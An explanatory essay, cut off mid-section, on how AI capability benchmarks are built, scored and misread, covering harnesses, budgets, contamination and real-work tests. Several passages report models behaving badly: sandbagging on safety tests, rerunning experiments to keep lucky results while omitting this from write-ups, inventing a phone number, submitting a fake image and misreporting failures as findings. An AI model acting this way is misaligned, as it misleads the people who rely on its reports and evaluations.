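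Saturation also lowers the index in this example. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room to improve in mathematics, while its puzzle score could still rise. A model that matched the current best ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5% and got full marks on AIME would have an index of 0.50, even if it still miscounted the mugs. That is close to the lowest index that two nearly perfect scores can give.

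The choice of human group matters as much as the choice of tasks. The mathematics baseline comes from people who sat AIME, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from a general sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary adults would average 1 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be about 8 standard deviations above them, which the formula clips to 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 with no change in its answers. Gemini 3 Pro would also be clipped to 3, so the index would no longer reflect its gain in mathematics over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

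### What this does to "human-level" and AGI

Whether an AI model has reached "human level" depends on which tasks count, which people it is compared with, and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so there is no single point at which AI becomes human-level. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a standard deviation above people on the average of those two tasks, but a full standard deviation below them on one of the two.

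Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) handle that last choice differently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapt tests that psychologists use on people, and allow up to 10 points for each. A system with all 100 points is an AGI. GPT-4 had 27 and GPT-5, in 2025, had 57:

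| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Because each ability is worth at most 10 points, excellent mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. But a total below 100 doesn't show which abilities are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 and still be unable to store new memories, and they advise reporting the whole profile of scores.

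The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that, although the list of abilities comes from an established theory, the weighting, the adaptation of human tests and the rule for adding up the results are all discretionary. If storing new memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score 51.

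Levels of AGI, an earlier scheme by Morris and others, grades systems by performance percentiles, with names such as Emerging, Competent and Expert. Morris and colleagues now say that a system's level depends on its floor, the general standard it reaches across all skills. They call individual strengths above that floor spikes. A system that is Expert at coding and Emerging at most other things is therefore still at the Emerging level, though they think a jagged system could transform parts of society long before its floor reaches AGI.

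The two approaches agree once a system has no serious gaps left, but before then they can differ widely on how much progress has been made. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework more than doubled, while the lowest of the ten ability scores, for long-term memory, stayed at zero. A forecaster who extrapolated the total would expect AGI within a few years, while one who tracked the lowest score would see no progress and would want to know when someone will solve long-term memory.

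## How tools, budgets and test conditions change the measured frontier

Even on one test of one ability, the same model can get two very different scores. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games without instructions, and 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The order of the leading models also depends on the set-up, according to figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize:

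| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from a list of best results that doesn't label the set-up, but it is presumably the adapter score.

These percentages measure efficiency as well as success. The test compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

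In the standard set-up, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes, so the score shows which model does best under equal conditions. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that the provider built. Its score shows how well the model can play with those features switched on. The adapter score is no longer very useful for ranking the leading models, because they are all so close to the maximum score.

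The two set-ups grew out of a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a set-up that discarded its reasoning after each action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's rerun, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparison requires a standard approach without provider-specific settings. I think both are right. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

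When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave only the higher of the model's two scores, 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (another word for scaffold). But the headline overstates the harness's effect. The same two features had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which left it well under 50%, so most of the 99.9% must depend on the newer model.

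### Reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before acting. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels on both set-ups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost (dollars) | Adapter score | Adapter cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 49,791 | 96.7% | 23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 38,166 | 98.0% | 21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 48,090 | 98.4% | 19,285 |
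| High | 54.8% | 40,705 | 99.9% | 18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37,317 | 98.4% | 18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26,098 | 98.6% | 17,332 |

As effort increases from low, the standard score rises by 21 points, then 16, then 5, then 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling-off as typical. With the adapter, more effort made almost no difference, so the gain from changing one condition can depend heavily on the others.

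More reasoning effort also made the runs cheaper overall, probably because a model that plans better makes fewer moves and so needs fewer requests. More reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily mean more spending, at least in a long game.

More reasoning can make a model perform worse. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, scored 7.9% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems with its long "thinking" mode on, because on 93% of them it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. With that mode off and the same limit, it scored between 44% and 52%, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights. Most of this sixfold gain came from fixing the repetition, which anybody could have avoided by turning thinking mode off, rather than from better mathematical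 ability. Astra's edits to a Google model that rarely repeats itself in this way raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### More attempts

Suppose that a model has probability $p_n$ of solving question $n$ on each independent try. If it gets $k$ tries and one success is enough, its expected score on $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_n)^k\right]$$

The benefit of extra attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread across questions. A model with a 50% chance on every question would score 99.9% with ten tries. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half also scores 50% on one try, but would still score 50% with a thousand. Real models are somewhere in between, so a single-try score isn't enough to predict how much extra attempts would help.

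Extra attempts also require a way to recognise the right answer. In a game, the player can see when a level is complete, but nothing in a medical question shows whether an answer is correct.

### Tools, scaffolds and extra training

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find paths, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

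A scaffold can impose a method as well as supply tools. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official set-up and 95.4% with Schema, though its weights were unchanged.

Extra training changes the model itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes adapting an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters for ARC Prize's 2026 competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware. Frieder compressed the model to fit the hardware, had several agents write and test candidate programs, and trained the model further on records of the agents' runs, but never on the test games. The best entries scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3.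 Frieder credits the combination of techniques rather than any single one.

Training aimed at one kind of puzzle can also make up for a lack of size. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists Inkling, a general-purpose model from July 2026, at 36.5%. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, and their similarity doesn't show that the small model has Inkling's general ability.

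### How a budget can reorder models

In December 2025 the winner of ARC Prize's competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task, while the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Which of these two systems was the better choice depended on whether the buyer could spend $2.20 per task.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, and their averages show the same effect among ordinary models. With no limit on cost, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 69%, at 1.7 cents per question. GPT-5-mini came first with 68% when the limit was one cent per question, and GPT-5-nano came first with 64% when it was a fifth of a cent.

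Model rankings can also change with the budget, because some models gain more from extra spending than others. For example, if model X scores 40% at a budget of one dollar and gains 5 points each time the budget doubles, while model Y starts at 25% and gains 10, X leads by 5 points at four dollars, they tie at eight, and Y leads by 5 points at sixteen. Testing at a single budget therefore means that the tester's choice of budget partly determines which model ranks higher. Publishing the whole curve of scores against budget avoids this, though it costs more.

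A newer model may shift the entire curve of score against time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. GPT-6 Astra therefore ranks higher at any time limit above about 40 minutes, unless GPT-5.6 Sol does better with less time.

### Choosing a model for each question

Fowler and colleagues asked how well people could do by using 21 models together. They define the "capability frontier" as the best quality obtainable at each level of cost when a chooser can send each question to a different model. Their benchmarks cover coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, instruction following and agentic tasks. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers used prices from 1 January 2026.

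The chooser is an oracle, meaning an idealised device that knows each model's true success rate on each question. For every question it gives each model a combined score,

$$\alpha Q-(1-\alpha)C$$

where $Q$ is quality and $C$ is cost, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and then picks the model with the highest score. With $\alpha=1$ it ignores cost. Lowering $\alpha$ makes it accept worse answers to save money, and running through all the values from 0 to 1 traces the frontier.

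Fowler and colleagues also studied a second device, which works after the models have answered. All 21 models answer each question, once or ten times each, and a perfect judge picks out a right answer if there is one. The averages across the 16 benchmarks were:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question (cents) | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each benchmark | 82.4% | 17 | – |
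| Oracle, ignoring cost | 88.8% | 8 | 54% |
| Oracle, matching the best single model | 82.4% | 2 | – |
| Perfect judge, one answer per model | 91.7% | 93 | 66% |
| Perfect judge, ten answers per model | 95.2% | 934 | 82% |

The third row is the source of the claimed 85% saving, which is the average of the savings on the 16 benchmarks.

### Why the best of many noisy averages is too high

Fowler and colleagues estimated each model's true success rate on a question from ten runs, since the true rate can't be observed. Let $\mu_{nl}$ be the true rate for model $l$ on question $n$, and $\bar x_{nl}$ the share of right answers it gave in $G$ runs. The oracle's true accuracy is the average of $\max_l \mu_{nl}$ over all questions. Replacing $\mu_{nl}$ with $\bar x_{nl}$ gives an estimate that is too high.

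The proof is short. The highest observed average is at least as high as the observed average of any particular model. Its expected value is therefore at least $\mu_{nl}$ for every $l$, including the model that is truly best:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_l \bar x_{nl}\right]\;\ge\;\max_l \mu_{nl}$$

Each model's average is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest average tends to come from a model that was lucky.

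Take 21 models that each have exactly a 50% chance on some question. Choosing between them is worthless, and the oracle's true accuracy is 50%. With ten runs each, though, the luckiest model will on average have got 79% right. With 100 runs the figure is about 59%, and with 1,000 it is about 53%. For $L$ equally good models whose results have standard deviation $\sigma$, Fowler and colleagues approximate the bias as

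$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}$$

The formula overstates the bias in this example, giving 39 points with ten runs when the exact answer is 29, but it shows that the bias grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Halving the bias therefore takes four times as many runs.

In the real data, the bias in accuracy was much smaller, averaging 1.2%, because models mostly got a given question right every time or wrong every time, which left few lucky answers to select. The bias was largest on BigCodeBench, a programming test, where the naive estimate was 53.6% and the corrected one was 49.1%. Costs were more distorted, with the oracle's average cost per question rising from 5.4 cents in the naive estimate to 8.3 cents after correction.

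To correct the bias, Fowler and colleagues calculated the naive estimate for different numbers of runs and extrapolated to infinitely many. In their simulations, the bias followed a simple power law only from about 50 runs. They had ten, so they fitted a more flexible curve. They checked this method on simulated data with known answers and against a second statistical model. The method is reasonable, but the corrected figures still depend on an extrapolation.

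This kind of selection also happens outside such studies. Schema's published scores come from running one configuration on every game, rerunning the games that scored below 80 with a stronger one, and keeping the higher score for each. Games that scored low through bad luck get a second try, while those that scored high through good luck keep their scores, so luck alone can raise the overall result. Some of the gain surely comes from the stronger configuration, but the final score doesn't show how much.

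### Are these gains available today?

Fowler and colleagues describe the gains as "achievable today with existing models and straightforward inference-time strategies", but they also say that their frontier is not a deployment strategy. The second description seems more accurate to me.

With the oracle, average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the average error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. The 54% is larger because it averages the reductions on the separate benchmarks, and some of the biggest were on nearly saturated tests. On a Python test, accuracy went from 97.4% to 99.5%, which counts as an 80% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a much harder agentic test, it went from 40.8% to 49.0%, which counts as 14%. Calculated from average error rates, the 82% becomes 73%. That figure is a share of errors and corresponds to a 13-point rise in accuracy, although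 the paper's subtitle says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance.

A router, which is a real system for choosing between models, has to predict from a question's wording which model will answer it correctly, whereas the oracle already has that information. RouteLLM, an earlier router cited by Fowler and colleagues, cut costs by up to half, compared with the oracle's 85%. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that much of the oracle's saving comes from information that no router has.

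A perfect judge, one that always picks a correct answer if there is one, is a stronger assumption. GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, has four answer options per question, so 21 random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time. An accuracy of 100% with a perfect judge on that test is therefore almost no evidence of the models' ability. With ten answers from each model, the judge has 210 to choose from. Even if each had only a 1% chance of being right, at least one would be right for 88% of questions.

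These calculations also leave out the cost of the judge. Even counting only the answers, the 82% setting costs about 55 times as much as the best single model, so the paper's description of it as a gain "at matched cost" is wrong. Fowler and colleagues expect it would be much cheaper to ask the models one at a time and stop at the first right answer. That is probably true, but this method needs the same perfect judge.

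How much of the gain users can get in practice depends on how well they can check answers. A proof checker is close to a perfect judge and takes little compute, so making many attempts at a formal proof is practical. Thorough tests are nearly as good for checking code. On MedCalcBench, which tests medical calculations, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 96.6% with a perfect judge, but this gain is less useful in practice because a doctor who could reliably pick the right result out of 210 would have little need for the models.

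The models also date from 2025, and combining models helps only if they have different strengths. In simulations by Fowler and colleagues, the oracle's advantage grew as the questions covered a more even mix of topics. If one current model were best at nearly everything, choosing between models would gain little.

### Why a score is a lower bound

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtained and the score the model could have reached with the best elicitation. Testers can't measure it directly, because they know only the results of the methods they have tried. If a model completes a task without cheating, testers know it can do the task with the help it was given, but if it fails, they know only that their method didn't work.

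GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on these games, but a run with a different scaffold showed that it could play them. A low score is therefore weak evidence, in safety decisions, that a model lacks a capability. This reasoning holds only for fair runs, because leaked answers, cheating and selective reporting can all push a score above what the model can really do.

Testers can usually narrow the gap between a model's measured and actual ability with more skill and money. That may not work if the model deliberately does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for sandbagging by giving a model matched tasks under different descriptions. In an invented example, a model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks presented as ordinary work, but 45% of matched tasks presented as a safety test. A tester who used only the safety version would miss a quarter of the ability that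 the other version revealed.

This comparison works only if the description affects how hard the model tries. A model that held back equally under both descriptions would show no difference, so even the 60% is a lower bound.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz warns of sandbagging by GPT-6.2 Astra, which would make its scores too low. He also finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which could make its scores too high on tests graded by another AI.

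## How well benchmark scores predict real work

Better test conditions can bring a score closer to what a model can do on that test, but they can't make the test a good guide to anything else. Researchers describe this problem with two terms from psychology, construct validity and predictive validity. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it names, such as reasoning. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance elsewhere, such as in a job. A benchmark can have construct validity without predictive validity. For example, school arithmetic problems may measure school arithmetic very well and still be a poor guide to whether a model can keep a company's accounts.

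### Tests and the abilities they name

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each one's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

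Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. About 38% reused material from human exams or older benchmarks, which can introduce hidden limits. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it solves problems with large numbers.

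Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should precisely define the ability they want to measure, keep unrelated skills such as formatting from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks. They should also disclose the limits of any reused material, prepare for questions leaking into training data, report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and explain why the test matters for real uses.

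The percentages are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately on the 46 papers they coded twice. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. The rankings agreed about as well across the two labels as within them. A single general ability behind most scores, like the large first factor in *One Capability or Many?*, would produce this pattern, and Desai and colleagues didn't separate it out. Either way, a higher score on a reasoning test is weak evidence that a model is better at reasoning in particular.

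Whether two tests rank models similarly can depend more on how they are marked than on what they are meant to measure. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format (multiple choice, exact matching or an AI judge) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Some tests also look plainly mislabelled. In a typical question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

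### When the test is in the training data

Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith.

The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind, or change the names and numbers in the old ones, and compare scores. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well on both sets. On GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, scores fell significantly when models were given new, similar questions, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

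A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder, not because it saw the old ones in training. Testers can check this by giving both sets to people, or to models trained before the old questions were published. They also need enough questions. If a model scores 90% on 100 old questions and 80% on 100 new ones, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so even this ten-point drop is only just convincing.

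A case from October 2026 was easier to diagnose because the testers read the model's work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The paper describing that method was not in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Before the write-up was finished, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which probably had been trained on the paper. Both new models showed signs of having memorised its details.

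GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score of any model, using a method it derived from a partial copy of the published one. Its write-up didn't mention the source, but the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO", the published method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye attributed most of the score to memory. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the new generation was better at inventing methods.

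### One long project, watched closely

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (May 2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues proposed testing an agent on one or a few long, messy projects, usually involving real websites, customers or companies. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server. Experts read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

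Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can really do. Companies can train on any task that is precise enough for a program to mark, which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low, because an agent may fail a task over a rate limit or an awkward button, and testers who run hundreds of tasks can't afford to spend $1,000 on each.

In one trial, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They deliberately kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

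People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The project cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on development and nearly all the rest on checking Apple's review. Partway through the wait, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being prompted, which cut its costs from $35 an hour to $3.

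The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded a success and missed both problems.

One success proves the task is possible, but it's weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds one time in five could easily have succeeded on this attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't cleanly rank models and are hard to repeat, because websites and reviewers change. The result also depends on which obstacles the testers choose to remove. The testers classed the crash as an infrastructure problem, although the agent's own scaffold crashed, and a customer who had paid for a working product might reasonably count that as a failure.

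Realism doesn't guarantee construct validity either. In another experiment that Kapoor and colleagues survey, Claude agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, but it was less efficient than the standard GCC compiler running without optimisations. Enthusiasts compared it with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with what a competent engineer would deliver. The experiment couldn't settle the dispute because its design didn't specify which comparison it was testing.

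### Work that clients pay for

The *Remote Labor Index* keeps much of this realism and has enough projects to produce a meaningful percentage. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, along with the original instructions and files. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Of the 240 projects, 230 are private.

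An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and trained people compare their work. The project counts as automated if the agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The July 2026 figures below appear in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and Anthropic published the November figures.

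| Tested | Model or agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise comes from better set-ups. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, the July update added a second agent that played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, because its tokens cost more. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 projects, but it would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

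The index doesn't measure the share of remote jobs that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with a client, work whose results take time to appear, and some types of programming. Freelancers also get more complete instructions than employees often do.

Comparing general benchmark scores with results on the Remote Labor Index gives a rough check on whether those scores predict paid work. In November, Epoch AI's index had Fable 5.2 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also led on the Remote Labor Index, but nobody could have predicted from the five-point lead that it would complete twice as many projects. Time horizons may predict paid work even less well. They assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and 新智元 reports that this holds in fields such as programming but did not hold for the Remote Labor Index projects.

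Automatic marking also introduced errors. When the index's makers tried AI judges in place of people, the judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one design project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of its 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model.

Programming benchmarks can also overstate how well an agent would do in real work, even though their tests are unusually good. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes a reported fault in real open-source software, and the fix counts if it passes automated tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite a METR study which found that the people who maintain such projects would reject many of the fixes that pass. The tests check whether the program behaves correctly in the cases someone anticipated, but maintainers also have to work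 with the code afterwards.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, but their output on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. These results are compatible because if a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each of them 65% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

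Some of the mistakes were basic. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. However, the average leaves out one success, because Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. A test that removes tasks once AI can do them will understate how much of the job AI has taken over.

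### Open-ended research

AI's ability to do AI research matters more than its ability to do most other work, because it affects how fast the frontier moves. Most tests of this ability measure how much an agent can improve a fixed metric, such as the speed of a training run. Two studies from 2026 used less clearly defined tasks.

Owen and Bye tested whether AI models could invent methods. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, and compared each model's improvement over a strong baseline with the improvement from the published human method. Sol achieved 15% of the human gain at equal running time. A generous reading would give it 35%, but its method slowed training down. Fable 5's method failed to improve on the baseline.

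Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the lucky results, which raises a score just as picking the best of many noisy averages does. Their reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out, so a manager who trusted the reports would have thought the projects had gone well. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the human paper, it couldn't match the paper's result, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

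In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agent had six days per question, $3,000 for its own model use, and GPUs for experiments. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

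The agent handled the engineering well. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

It failed on judgment. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious idea within ten hours, after small, weak experiments, and never fundamentally changed course again. When its own AI reviewer rejected every draft, it added caveats instead of designing better experiments. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

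Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. A better scaffold might have helped, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it used OpenAI's own scaffold on one of the questions. Owen and Bye used only one human method as their standard. The two studies differed on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by Opus 4.8, which tended to withdraw its more marketable claims.

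A model that can't complete a research project alone may still be very useful to a researcher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had one clear measure of success, and agents do best on tasks of that kind. The pilot also compared Fable 5 only with an older model, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI.

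### The wrong average

Even a valid and uncontaminated benchmark can mislead a buyer whose work has a different mix of tasks. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains one reason with a bridge. The pillars are things the AI knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which get riskier as the gaps get longer. Suppose that gaps of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average gap is 5 metres, but somebody crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap underfoot is

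$$0.2\times 2+0.8\times 8=6.8\text{ metres}$$

A person who can tolerate an average gap of 6 metres would trust the bridge based on the simple average but refuse to cross based on the experienced average. If the pillars stand at random, the experienced average is double the simple one. Doubling the number of pillars halves both averages but leaves their ratio unchanged, which is why Gans expects surprising failures to persist as average scores improve. A user who could see the pillars would cross only the short gaps, and so could benefit from a system that isn't safe to use blindly.

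This result occurs because the benchmark counts every gap once, whatever its length. A benchmark that drew its questions at random from people's actual tasks would give 6.8 metres, and the problem would disappear. Few benchmarks do this. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% used random sampling of any kind.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans applies the idea to organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. Let $L_i$ be a system's error rate on tasks of type $i$, $w_i$ the share of those tasks in the benchmark, and $v_i$ their share in the buyer's work. In this simple form, the buyer's error rate exceeds the benchmark's by

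$$\sum_i (v_i-w_i)L_i$$

The difference is positive when the buyer's work leans towards tasks that the system does badly, and negative when it leans towards tasks the system does well. Here is an invented example with two systems:

| | Share of benchmark | Share of buyer's work | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | 60% | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Analysing data | 30% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
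| Reading charts | 10% | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Average on the benchmark | | | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Average for the buyer | | | 19.4% | 10.0% |

System A scores higher on the benchmark but would make almost twice as many mistakes for this buyer. Gans therefore wants providers to publish scores by type of task, so that organisations can weight them to match their own work. Weighted scores would have revealed the problem here, though the scores for each type are less precise. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions split evenly into 20 types, an 80% score on the 50 questions of one type has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. A buyer with a lot at stake may do better to test the systems on a sample of its own work.

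## How far other models and studies lie behind the frontier

The right model for a buyer's work need not be the best one available, and most published studies also test something weaker than the best. One way to describe the distance is the gap in points between the frontier and the follower on a single date. Another is the lag, the time since the frontier first reached the follower's level. Let $F(t)$ be the frontier's score at time $t$, $C$ the follower's score, and $t_C$ the date when the frontier first reached $C$. Then

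$$\text{gap}=F(t)-C,\qquad \text{lag}=t-t_C$$

If the frontier rises by a steady $r$ points a year, the lag in years is the gap divided by $r$. At 14 ECI points a year, a 7-point gap is a lag of half a year. Ho and colleagues did an early version of this calculation. The ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the record rose by 0.55 units a year. That gap equals $0.2/0.55 \approx 0.36$ years, or a little over four months, and they concluded that the leading companies were probably a few months apart.

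### When the conversion fails

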